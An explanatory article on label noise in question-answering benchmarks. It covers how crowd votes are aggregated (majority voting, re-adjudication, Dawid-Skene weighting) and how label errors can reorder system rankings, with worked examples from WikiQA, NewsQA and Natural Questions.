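# Majority votes, re-adjudication and label noise in question-answering benchmarks

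## What is a gold label, and how does it decide which system ranks higher?

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with answers that its builders treat as correct, called gold labels. Researchers score each system by comparing its output with those answers, then rank the systems by score. The answers mostly come from people, often crowd workers who earn a few cents per task on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. These workers make mistakes and also disagree in good faith, but the builders have to publish a single answer key. That key will contain some errors, and correcting them might change the ranking.

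The gold label is the answer or mark that counts as correct when a researcher scores a system. An annotator is a person who supplies labels. People writing about crowd platforms usually say "worker", while "assessor" is the word for the trained judges of TREC, a long-running series of evaluations that the US standards agency NIST organises. Label noise is the mismatch between the gold labels and the answers that are actually correct. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the truth as "unobserved" in its definition of label noise. Nobody has a list of the correct answers to check against, so an estimate of label noise always compares the gold labels with a second, ideally more careful, attempt at labelling.

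### What the annotators label

In answer sentence selection, a system receives a question and a list of sentences and must rank the sentences that answer the question above those that do not. Each sentence is labeled yes or no. For *SelQA* (Jurczyk, Zhai and Choi, 2016), workers read a section of a Wikipedia article, between 3 and 25 sentences long, wrote a question about it and selected the sentence or sentences that answer it. Any sentence the worker did not select is labeled no, so most labels in such a dataset are noes that no worker explicitly gave. WikiQA, a dataset for the same task, takes its questions from Bing search logs. In a harder variant, answer triggering, the list may contain no answer, and the system should then select nothing.

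In span extraction, the answer is a stretch of words in a given passage. Annotators may disagree about where it begins and ends, so one marks "monsoon trough" and another marks "movement of the monsoon trough". The test questions in *SQuAD* (2016), a benchmark of this type, have at least three reference answers each, and a system needs to match only one of them. Some passages do not contain the answer. In QuAC, where the questions form a dialogue, a reference answer may read "cannot answer". *BOS Summary* (2026) restates QuAC's scoring rule, which is a kind of vote. If at least half of the references are "cannot answer", the system earns credit only by abstaining. Otherwise the scorer discards those references and uses the rest.

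When a question needs a short answer and comes without a passage, the system uses a large collection of text, such as Wikipedia, and returns a name, a date or a phrase. The gold label is a list of acceptable strings. In the older TREC evaluations, assessors made the labels only after the systems had run. According to NIST's *Question Answering Track*, each system in the TREC-8 track returned a ranked list of up to five responses of limited length for each of 200 questions. Assessors then judged the responses.

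A multiple-choice question has a few options, and the key marks one as correct and the rest as wrong. According to *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), many such questions were first written for school examinations, and their writers tried to make every option plausible. If the key names the wrong option, systems that chose the right one lose a point and systems that chose the one in the key gain a point.

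### From labels to scores

Accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly, and it suits tasks with one correct answer per question. Changing a question's label can affect the order of two systems only if they answered that question differently, because otherwise their accuracies change by the same amount. Suppose the builders of a multiple-choice benchmark with *n* questions change one label from B to C. If the first system answered B and the second C, the first loses 1/*n* and the second gains 1/*n*, so the gap between them shifts by 2/*n*, or 0.2 percentage points on 1,000 questions.

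Exact match extends accuracy to free text. The scoring program converts the prediction and the gold answers to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". It then gives the prediction 1 if it is identical to any gold answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers often also report F1, which gives partial credit for the words that the prediction and the gold answer share.

Sentence selection and the early TREC tasks need scores for ranked lists. The reciprocal rank of a question is 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer in the system's list, or 0 if the list contains no correct answer. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of this number over the set of questions *Q*:

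$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_j}$$

Mean average precision (MAP) takes in all the correct answers. Go down the list, stop at each correct sentence, and note what fraction of the sentences so far are correct. The average of these fractions is the average precision for the question, and a correct sentence that the system never returned enters it as 0. In the notation of Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, with *m* correct answers to question *j*:

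$$\text{MAP} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|}\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{k=1}^{m_j}\text{Precision}(R_{jk})$$

where *R<sub>jk</sub>* is the list from the top down to the *k*-th correct answer. When every question has exactly one correct answer, MAP and MRR are equal.

A question from *SelQA* shows the effect a single label can have. The question is who felt that the television series *Criminal Minds* had confusing characters, and the source text is four sentences on the show's reception. One sentence reports that a Chicago Tribune reviewer criticised the confusing plots and characters. Another quotes the New York Times on "confusing maladies, applied to too many characters". The Tribune sentence plainly answers the question, and the Times sentence might also answer it.

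Suppose that system X ranks the Times sentence first and the Tribune sentence second, and that system Y ranks them in the opposite order. If both sentences have the gold label "yes", each system has a correct answer in first place and a reciprocal rank of 1. A second annotator then decides that confusing maladies are not confusing characters and changes the Times sentence's label to "no". The first correct answer in X's list is now in second place, so X's reciprocal rank drops to 0.5 while Y's stays at 1. Y now ranks higher than X, although neither system's output has changed.

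Over 200 questions, that one label lowers X's MRR by only 0.0025, but that is enough to reverse the order of two systems whose scores differed by less.

Labels further down the list have less effect on MRR. If the original labels stay the same except that a worker wrongly accepts the sentence X ranked fourth, which says only that the show may be a hit, X still has a reciprocal rank of 1. Its average precision falls from 1 to (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3, or about 0.92, because X ranked this third "correct" sentence below a wrong one.

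### Four things that go by the name of noise

People use "noise" for at least four different problems, and they need different remedies.

The simplest kind of label noise is the careless error, where a worker clicks the wrong box or misreads the instructions. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) offers a workable test for such errors. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people saw the labels and reasons again, and a label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason. These slips are more or less random, and other workers usually don't repeat them.

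A systematic error is one that many workers share because something in the question, the instructions or the reference material misleads them all in the same way. For example, suppose the question is who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. Jack Nicholson won in 1976, for a 1975 film, but lists of the awards often go by the year of the film, so every worker who consults such a list will accept Nicholson. Asking more workers who use these lists does not help, because they will make the same mistake. Machine-learning papers have terms for the difference between random and systematic errors. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes labels that are "noisy completely at random", which arise when someone flips the labels of randomly chosen examples, from labels that are "noisy not at random". The paper describes the second type as closer to what happens in practice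 when many less knowledgeable people, or automatic rules, do the labelling.

Some questions have several defensible answers. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that annotators mostly disagreed on questions that were ambiguous (the corporate tax rate in Great Britain), that asked for a list (who dies in *The Lost City of Z*) or whose answer changes with time (the latest series of a television show). Two careful people can answer such questions differently without either making a mistake, because the problem is in the question or in the demand for a single answer.

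Finally, the key may omit a correct answer even when every answer it lists is right. For example, the gold list for a question about Beijing's previous name includes "Peking" but not "Jicheng", so a system that correctly answers "Jicheng" gets an exact-match score of 0. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing answer. An equivalent answer expresses the gold answer in other words, while an alternative-correct answer is a different answer that is also right. No list could include every correct reply to "name three cities in Europe", so the line between an incomplete key and a question with many answers is not always sharp. In sentence selection, the same fault occurs when a worker does not tick a good sentence.

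Under the strict definition, careless errors, systematic errors and missing answers are all label noise, because in each case the gold labels differ from what is correct. A question with several defensible answers has label noise only if some of them are missing from the answer key.

### Test labels and training labels

A wrong label has different effects in training data and test data. A system that learns from a great many training examples can often learn well despite some wrong labels, because the errors vary and the correct labels outweigh them. Test labels determine the score. The scoring program treats each one as true, so a wrong label can give credit for a wrong answer or deny it for a right one, and other examples don't correct for this. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) makes this point about items with no single best answer, which may be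 usable for training but are still poor benchmark items. Benchmark builders also rarely revisit test labels after release, and later benchmarks copy them, errors included.

Random errors in the test labels do relatively little harm to a comparison of systems if they depend only on the true label and not on the particular item. But some items mislead the people who label them, so errors can also depend on the item. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* points out that a model can then learn from its training data the same biases that produced the errors in the test set. If workers have accepted Nicholson-type answers in both sets, a system that has learned to give them will score above a system that answers correctly.

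### Measuring how far two rankings agree

To find out whether better labels would change a ranking, a researcher scores the same systems twice, once with each set of labels, and compares the two orders. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which works on pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same system ahead, and discordant if they do not. For *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* gives the formula as

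$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant} - \text{discordant}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

Here are four invented systems before and after someone corrects the labels:

| System | MRR, original labels | MRR, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.51 | 0.52 |

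The order goes from A, B, C, D to A, C, B, D. Four systems make six pairs. Five of them are concordant and one, B with C, is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A single swap between neighbours lowers tau this much because there are so few pairs. Each discordant pair lowers tau by 2 divided by the number of pairs, so a tau value is hard to interpret without knowing the number of systems. With 41 systems there are 820 pairs, one swap lowers tau by about 0.002, and a tau of 0.95 corresponds to about twenty discordant pairs.

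*A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) notes that the number of discordant pairs also equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. If A fell from first place to last and the others kept their order, the change would take three swaps, and tau would be (3 − 3)/6, or 0. These formulas assume no two systems tie. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and researchers use adjusted versions of tau when ties are common.

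Spearman's correlation, written as the Greek letter rho, compares positions where Kendall's tau compares pairs. For each system, take the difference *d* between its two positions and square it. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the example, B and C each move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The same swap gives a tau of 0.67, so values of tau and rho cannot be compared directly. Squaring also makes rho more sensitive than tau to one system moving many places. If A falls from first to last, rho is −0.2.

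Neither measure depends on where in the ranking a swap occurs. If A and B had changed places instead of B and C, tau would still be 0.67 and rho 0.8, but a different system would rank first.

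## How are several workers' votes turned into one label?

The simplest way to combine workers' votes is majority voting, which gives every vote equal weight and assigns the item the label that more than half of the workers chose. With three or more options there may be no such label, and benchmark builders then usually take the most frequent one, which is called the plurality rule. Neither rule accounts for who cast the votes or how hard the item was. Builders improve on them by collecting more votes where the first ones conflict or by giving some workers' votes more weight than others.

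### WikiQA's procedure

Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) labeled *WIKIQA* with a cheap first pass and extra votes on the disputed items. They sampled 3,050 questions from queries in Bing's logs that at least five users had typed and that had led to clicks on a Wikipedia page. The candidate answers are the sentences in that page's opening summary. For example, the summary for "Who wrote second Corinthians?" has two sentences. The first places the letter among the books of the New Testament, and the second names Paul the Apostle and Timothy as its writers.

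A worker sees the question, the page title and the whole summary, and is asked, "Does the short paragraph answer the question?" If the worker clicks "No", the software marks every sentence in the paragraph as wrong. If the worker clicks "Yes", a checkbox appears beside each sentence, and the worker ticks the ones that answer the question in isolation. In the slides Yih used to present the dataset, the instruction adds that workers should assume the pronouns have already been resolved. So "He wrote it in 1855" could count as an answer if the paragraph makes clear what "he" and "it" refer to. For the Corinthians question, a careful worker ticks only the second sentence.

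Three workers labeled the sentences for each question. If their labels for a sentence were inconsistent, different workers verified it, and the majority of all the votes determined the label. The finished dataset has 3,047 questions and 29,258 sentences, and 1,473 of the sentences (about 5%) are labeled "answer". For 1,805 of the questions, no sentence has that label.

Yang and colleagues don't report how many people were in the second set, how they handled ties, or how many sentences were disputed. Ties are possible if the second set added one or three votes to the first three, but not if it added two. The word "verified" is also ambiguous. The second workers may have labeled the sentences afresh, or they may have confirmed a proposed label, in which case their votes weren't independent.

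The opening screen saves a lot of work because most of the paragraphs contain no answer. But a worker who skims a paragraph and misses the answer rejects all of its sentences, about ten, with one click. If all three workers do this, their labels agree, so nobody looks at the paragraph again. The procedure therefore probably loses more real answers than a sentence-by-sentence check would.

Other builders leave disputes to one person. In the TREC-8 evaluation, for instance, an adjudicator had the last word where assessors differed.

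### What the second round buys

Suppose that each label is a yes or a no, that every worker is right with probability *q*, and that the workers' errors are independent. Three votes give the correct label if all three workers are right or exactly two are:

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

For *q* = 0.8 this is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6%. Now suppose the builders collect two more votes on each item where the three workers split, and use the majority of all five votes as the label. The table shows what happens to the items in both rounds.

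| Correct votes in the first round | Share of items | Share labeled correctly after round one | Share labeled correctly after round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 38.4% | 36.9% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0 | 6.1% |
| 0 | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| All items | 100% | 89.6% | 94.2% |

If two of the first three workers were right, the final label is wrong only if both added workers are wrong, which has a 4% chance of happening. If only one was right, the final label is right only if both added workers are right, which has a 64% chance.

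Five votes on every item would also give 94.2%, because two more votes can never overturn a unanimous three. The two-round scheme collects those two votes only on the 48% of items where the first three disagree, so it averages 3 + 2 × 0.48 = 3.96 votes per item instead of 5.

Under these assumptions, adding a third worker to the second round would not improve accuracy. The disputed items would then have six votes each, and 7.4% of all items would end in a three-three tie. If the builders break ties by coin flip, accuracy is again 94.2%, with an average of 4.44 votes per item. If they use a fixed rule, such as treating a tied sentence as a non-answer, the errors on tied items all go in one direction, which is why the missing tie rule in WikiQA matters.

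Builders who can collect votes one at a time can save more votes. In *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting*, Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021) analyse a rule that keeps asking for votes until one label leads by a fixed margin δ. With a margin of 2, votes can be treated as arriving in pairs. A pair that agrees ends the process, and a pair that disagrees cancels out. At *q* = 0.8, a pair agrees on the right label with probability 0.64 and on the wrong one with probability 0.04, so the final label is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94.1%. The process takes 2.94 votes on average, but nobody knows in advance how long a hard item will take. Amazon Mechanical Turk once offered this rule as a standard option and later removed it.

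All these figures assume that the votes are independent. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis list the conditions: no worker sees the others' votes, each vote comes from a worker newly drawn from a large pool, and the pool's average accuracy on an item stays the same during voting. Workers can differ in skill by any amount, but the figures no longer hold if a shared cause leads many of them to get the same item wrong.

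This affects the two-round scheme most, because it never reviews an item on which the first three workers agree. With independent errors, all three are wrong on 0.8% of the items, which accounts for about a seventh of the 5.8% of labels that end up wrong. The scheme does worse if accuracy still averages 0.8 but varies by item. For example, workers might be right 85% of the time on 90% of the items, but only 35% of the time on the other 10%, which are misleading, for instance because the usual reference lists date an award by the year of the film. The first three workers are then all wrong on 3.05% of the items, almost four times as many as before, and the second group never sees those items. The accuracy of the two-round scheme falls from 94.2% to 90.0%.

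More votes would not repair this. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority tends to the share of situations in which the average voter is more often wrong than right. In the example that share is 10%, so accuracy tends to 90%, roughly where five votes already stand. The paper also converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. If γ is the correlation between two workers' errors, then *n* votes have an effective number of

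$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

In the example γ is about 0.14, so five votes count as 3.2, and adding more votes never raises the effective count above about 7. The effective count measures only how closely the vote share clusters around its average. It doesn't mean that seven independent workers would make the same errors, because the misleading items are still there.

### Rare answers

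In tasks like sentence selection, where few candidates are answers, a worker can have high accuracy over all items even if most of the sentences they tick as answers are wrong. Take 1,000 sentences of which 50 answer their question, about the same proportion as in WikiQA. Suppose each worker recognises 80% of the answers and correctly rejects 95% of the non-answers. On average, one worker then ticks 40 real answers and 47.5 false ones (5% of 950), so more than half of the ticks are mistakes.

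| Procedure | Real answers marked | False answers marked | Share of marked answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 40.0 | 47.5 | 54% |
| Majority of three | 44.8 | 6.9 | 13% |
| Two-round scheme | 47.1 | 1.1 | 2% |

After a three-way vote, only about 1.2% of all labels are wrong, but about one in eight marked answers is false. MRR depends on the marked answers, so the second error rate is the relevant one.

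The second round works well here because it rechecks almost all the false answers. Of the 6.9 that survive the first vote, 6.8 won by two votes to one and go to the second group, while only about 0.1 had the support of all three workers. The second group reviews about 159 sentences, which adds 319 votes to the original 3,000. For 11% more money, the builders remove five-sixths of the false answers and recover almost half of the missed ones. The result would be worse if workers shared errors, because a sentence full of the question's keywords that all three tick by mistake stays in the key.

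### Weighing votes by reliability

Suppose the builders knew how accurate each worker was. Two workers who are each right 60% of the time say yes, and one who is right 90% of the time says no. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the no vote divides them by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds of yes are then 2.25/9, or 1 to 4, so the better label is no, even though most workers said yes. More generally, the best weight for a worker with accuracy *q* in a yes/no task is log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero.

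Nobody knows these accuracies, because nobody has the correct answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate both at once, in a study of doctors who had classified the same patients. Their model describes each worker by a confusion matrix. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, define its entries as the probabilities that worker *i* gives the label *l* when the true label is *c*. For a worker in the sentence example above, the matrix is

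| True label | Worker answers "no" | Worker answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 0.80 |

A yes from this worker multiplies the odds that the sentence is an answer by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a no divides them by 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, so the yes is stronger evidence. A single accuracy figure could not show this difference.

The estimation alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM). It usually starts from the majority votes. Write π<sup>(i)</sup><sub>cl</sub> for the entries of worker *i*'s matrix, ρ<sub>c</sub> for the share of items whose true label is *c*, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* for the label that worker *i* gave item *j*. The expectation step takes the current matrices as correct and computes, for each item, the probability *T<sub>jc</sub>* that its true label is *c*:

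$$T_{jc} = \frac{\rho_c \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{c\,x_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'} \rho_{c'} \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{c'\,x_{ij}}}$$

The maximisation step takes these probabilities as correct and recomputes the matrices and the shares, where *m* is the number of items and the sums for worker *i* run over the items that worker labeled:

$$\pi^{(i)}_{cl} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_{ij}=l} T_{jc}}{\sum_{j} T_{jc}}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j T_{jc}$$

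The second step estimates how often the worker said *l* on items that are probably *c*. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing, and each item then gets its most probable label.

In an invented example, Ann, Ben and Cal each label the same 100 sentences. The example uses the simplified version that Gao and Zhou analyse, where each worker has one accuracy for both labels and both labels are equally common. All three workers agree on 45 sentences. Ann is alone against the other two on 13, Ben on 21 and Cal on 21. Measured against the majority vote, Ann is right on 87 sentences and Ben and Cal on 79 each. Ann's odds of being right are therefore 0.87/0.13, or 6.7. Ben and Cal have odds of 3.8 each, which multiply to 14.2. On the 13 sentences where Ann disagrees with both of them, her label has a probability of 6.7/(6.7 + 14.2), or 32%, of being correct.

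But scoring the workers against the majority vote overstates the accuracy of all three, because each worker's own votes helped decide the majority. When the model recomputes the accuracies with the probabilities in place of the votes, Ann's drops to 0.85 and Ben's and Cal's drop further, to 0.74. The probability that Ann is right on her 13 sentences rises to 41%, passes 50% in the seventh round, and settles at 62%, with final accuracies of 0.90 for Ann and 0.70 for Ben and Cal. The final labels therefore follow Ann on all 13. If those accuracies are the true ones, a plain vote labels about 87 of the 100 sentences correctly and the model labels 90 correctly.

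### How much weighting gains

The gain depends on how much the workers differ. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues compared the two methods in *Mix and Match* (2018), using two sets of crowd judgments of whether a document is relevant to a search topic, a task close to sentence selection. NIST assessors had already judged the same documents. The set from the 2009 Million Query Track had 20,535 judgments on 3,277 documents. The set from the 2014 Web Track had about five judgments on each of 5,000 documents, and its workers also had to give reasons.

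| Collection | Agreement with NIST, majority vote | Agreement with NIST, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Million Query 2009 | 65% | 70% |
| Web Track 2014 | 80% | 81% |

The 2009 workers varied more in reliability, so the Dawid-Skene model had more to correct. Most of the improvement came from correcting for workers who accepted too many documents. In 2009 the majority vote accepted 25% of all documents against the judgment of the NIST assessors, and Dawid-Skene cut this to 17%. The opposite error rose from 10% to 13%. These rates are based on agreement with another group of people, who also make mistakes, so the one-point gain in the 2014 collection is too small to mean much.

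*Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation* (Qing, Endriss and colleagues) reports similar results with a simpler version of the same idea, which estimates each worker's accuracy once, from agreement with the plurality vote, and weights the votes accordingly. On 800 pairs of sentences with ten votes each, where workers judged whether one sentence follows from the other, weighting raised agreement with the gold labels from 85.6% to 93.3%. Part of this gain comes from ties. The plain vote tied on 65 pairs, all of which were counted as errors, and breaking those ties with a coin flip would have raised its score to about 90%. On the two other tasks, with three and four categories, weighting gained about one percentage point. Running the full alternation instead of a single estimate did not help on any of the three tasks.

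Simulations tend to show larger gains. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a test with 12 artificial workers: five experts, five mediocre ones and two who were wrong more often than right. Dawid-Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more of the labels than majority voting did. The lead was 3.0 to 3.5 points without the two workers who were usually wrong, and 8.7 to 10.8 points when workers missed positives more often than they gave false positives, a case that resembles sentence selection. Unlike real workers, though, artificial workers with fixed error rates behave as the Dawid-Skene model assumes.

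Several later methods change one part of the procedure. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares the common ones. WAWA uses no probability model and repeatedly reweights workers by how often they agree with the current consensus. GLAD models the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each worker. MACE is meant for finding spammers and assumes that a worker either gives the true label or produces noise.

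### When weighting fails

The model learns about a worker only by comparing that person's labels with other people's, so it needs enough of both. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found a threshold for this. Let *l* be the number of labels per item, *r* the number of items per worker, and *v* the average of (2*q* − 1)² over the workers, which is 0 for a crowd of random guessers and 1 for a perfect crowd. Weighting beats majority voting only if

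$$(l-1)(r-1)\,v^2 > 1$$

Below the threshold, their own weighting algorithm got worse with every round, so it was best to stop after the first, which amounts to a majority vote. They saw similar behaviour in other methods, including EM.

In their experiment 28 workers on Mechanical Turk compared colours, and *v* was about 0.175. With three labels per item, such workers would each have to label at least 18 items before weighting could help. The threshold is also optimistic for small datasets. In this experiment, it predicted that weighting would start to beat a plain vote at about five labels per item, but this happened at eight. On an open platform where many people do one short batch and leave, a plain vote may be as good as any other method. Karger and colleagues add that EM is sensitive to its starting point, so two runs on the same votes can end with different labels. Gao and Zhou point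 out that once the estimate of a worker's accuracy reaches exactly 0 or 1, it can never change, so they keep all the estimates slightly away from both values.

Shared errors do more damage to weighting than to plain voting, because the model treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Suppose Ann is right 80% of the time, Ben 75%, and Cal copies Ben. Ann says no, and Ben and Cal say yes. The model multiplies Ben's and Cal's odds of being right, 3 × 3 = 9, and compares them with Ann's 4, so yes wins with a probability of 69%. But Cal's copied vote adds no information, so the odds are really 3 to 4, and no is the better choice at 57%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case with three annotators, two of whom share mistakes. Dawid-Skene picks the wrong label there even when given each annotator's correct error rates. If it has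 to estimate the rates, the result can be worse, since Ben and Cal always agree and so look more reliable than Ann.

In Gao and Zhou's theoretical comparison, if most of the crowd are spammers, majority voting keeps making errors however many workers vote, while the error of the Dawid-Skene estimate still falls exponentially. But when the model's assumptions are wrong, Dawid-Skene can lose accuracy and majority voting is more robust. The case for Dawid-Skene seems weak for a benchmark with three votes per question from a large and changing crowd. The model makes more sense when the same few dozen people label hundreds of items each and some of them are clearly better than others.

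### Disputed text spans

Voting works only if some workers choose the same label. In span extraction, three careful workers may mark three different spans, so no answer gets more than one vote.

When workers disagree, the usual remedy is to have a second group choose among their answers. In *NEWSQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) did this for the NewsQA dataset of questions about CNN articles. They collected an average of 2.73 answers per question, but on 43.2% of the questions no two workers had marked the same answer. Other workers, an average of 2.48 for each of these questions, then saw the article, the question and the different answers, and either chose the best answer or rejected them all. In the end, two people agreed on an answer span for 86.0% of all the questions and agreed that the article gives no answer for another 9.5%. The remaining 4.5% stayed unresolved.

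Workers agree more easily when they choose from a list than when they answer from scratch, but some of that agreement happens by chance. If three workers click at random, with three candidates and the option to reject them all, at least two will agree 62.5% of the time. The second group also can't add an answer that the first group missed.

*Answer Quality Aware Aggregation for Extractive QA Crowdsourcing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from NewsQA in which the second-round vote produced a wrong gold label, although a good answer was among the candidates. The article is about Republican criticism of the judge Sonia Sotomayor, and the question is what the GOP leaders said. The answer that Newt Gingrich called Sotomayor a racist got no votes. The answer that "they were discriminated against" after someone threw out a promotion test got two votes and became the gold answer.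 But in the article a group of firefighters complains of discrimination, and Gingrich is the Republican leader.

Some researchers replace the second group with a program. *A Dataset of Crowdsourced Word Sequences* (Li and Fukumoto, 2019) tests three ways of choosing among free-text answers, using English translations of Japanese sentences by about ten workers per sentence. All three turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar answers are close together. Sequence majority voting averages the vectors and picks the answer nearest to the average. Sequence maximum similarity picks the answer with the greatest total similarity to the others. Reliability-aware aggregation also estimates a weight for each worker, which is larger the closer their answers are to the current consensus. It alternates between updating the weights and the consensus, much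 as Dawid-Skene does. The scores below are GLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the score a perfect chooser would get.

| Collection | Majority voting | Maximum similarity | Reliability-aware | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (250 sentences) | 0.193 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.499 |
| T1 (100 sentences) | 0.174 | 0.219 | 0.230 | 0.370 |
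| T2 (100 sentences) | 0.162 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.364 |

The adapted majority vote did worst on every collection, and all the methods stayed far below the perfect choice. Reliability weighting did best on two collections but not on J1. Li and Fukumoto think this may be because J1 had more weak workers. If many weak workers give similar answers, the consensus moves towards those answers and the method rates those workers as reliable, as with Ben and Cal.

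Answers are harder to compare than translations, because two spans can look alike when only one answers the question. When Zhu and colleagues applied the 2019 methods to the disputed questions in NewsQA, the top choice matched the second group's choice 48% of the time, no better than picking at random. They then computed each answer's vector from the whole passage, so that it reflects the context, and added a question-answering model's confidence in each span. They also trained a classifier to judge whether a span answers the question, using the questions on which the first group had agreed. On the 2,273 disputed test questions, using context alone raised the match rate to about 58%, and all three changes together raised it to 63%.

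The method still chose a different answer from people on more than a third of the disputed questions. This may be because the classifier was right on 81% of the answers to questions where workers had agreed at once, but on only 63% of the answers to disputed ones. The 63% match is also measured against the second group's votes, and in the Sotomayor example the program ranked the same wrong answer first. On two other datasets, SQuAD and Natural Questions, the best version reached 86% and 76%, but there Zhu and colleagues had to reconstruct the disputes from published labels and invent wrong answers to train the classifier. The method ignores differences between workers and assumes that each question has one correct answer. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024), a survey, describes other approaches, such as merging partly matching answers or discarding the most ambiguous items.

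More recent work lets the second stage write a new answer instead of choosing an old one. Li (2024), in *Human-LLM Hybrid Text Answer Aggregation for Crowd Annotations*, used the same translations and had five more workers, or the language model GPT-4, read the ten answers for each sentence and write their own version. A program then chose from the old and new answers. On J1 the best score without the second stage was 0.254, GPT-4's own versions averaged 0.273, and choosing from all three sources by maximum similarity gave 0.300. On T1 nothing beat the reliability-aware method applied to the original answers (0.238), and on T2 the score rose only from 0.234 to 0.237. GPT-4 cost less than a cent per sentence and the workers about 36 cents. But GPT-4's five versions of each sentence, made with different randomness settings, were nearly identical, so, as Li notes, generating a bad answer again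 may not give a better one.

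## How much agreement should be required, and what does agreement show?

Instead of requiring a majority, builders can accept any answer that at least one worker ticked, or only those that every worker ticked. The choice matters most when answers are rare. In the earlier sentence-selection example, each worker recognises 80% of the real answers and correctly rejects 95% of the other sentences. Suppose three of these workers label 1,000 sentences, 50 of which are answers.

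| Votes needed for "yes" | Real answers marked | False answers marked | Share of marked answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49.6 | 135.5 | 73% |
| Two of three | 44.8 | 6.9 | 13% |
| All three | 25.6 | 0.1 | under 1% |

If one vote is enough, the key contains almost every real answer, but nearly three-quarters of the sentences it marks as answers are wrong. Requiring all three workers to agree removes almost all of the false answers, but also half of the real ones. A system that finds one of those lost answers gets no credit for it. Researchers have scored the same TREC-8 systems under both extremes to see how much the choice matters.

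### Two annotators out of five

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) uses questions that people typed into Google. An annotator sees a question and a Wikipedia page and marks a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name, if there is one. If the page doesn't answer the question, the annotator marks nothing. Each training question has one annotation, while each development and test question has five, from different people.

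The scoring rule for long answers requires more agreement that a page has an answer than on what the answer is. If at least two of the five annotators marked an answer, the system must return one, and it gets credit for any answer marked by at least one of them. If fewer than two did, the system must return nothing.

To justify this rule, Kwiatkowski and three co-authors judged 139 sampled long answers, first separately and then together until they agreed. They found 59% clearly correct, 31% correct but debatable, and 10% wrong. They then collected 24 more annotations for each question. Where at least 40% of the 25 annotators had marked some answer, 114 of the 122 sampled answers were acceptable. Below 40%, the paper reports that "over 35%" of the answers were wrong but prints the count as 11 of 17, which is 65%. The count must be 6, because only that fits the 10% total. So most answers below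 the threshold seem to have been acceptable too, although 17 is a very small sample.

Five annotators are also a small sample. If 20% of all annotators would mark an answer on some page, the chance that at least two of five will mark one is 26%. The chance rises to 50% if about 31% would, and to 66% if 40% would. For pages in this range, another five annotators could easily produce the opposite gold label. One annotator scored against five others reached an F1 of 73.4, compared with 87.2 for a "super-annotator" that returned the most popular answer of 20 people, or nothing if fewer than eight of them had answered.

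### Keeping several answers

*SQuAD* sets no agreement threshold for its development and test questions, and it counts a prediction as correct if it matches any reference answer. For 2.6% of these questions, at least one of the workers who supplied the extra answers found no answer in the paragraph. *SQuAD* estimates human performance by treating the second answer to each test question as a prediction and the others as references. People exactly matched a reference 77.0% of the time, and most of the mismatches were about which words to include.

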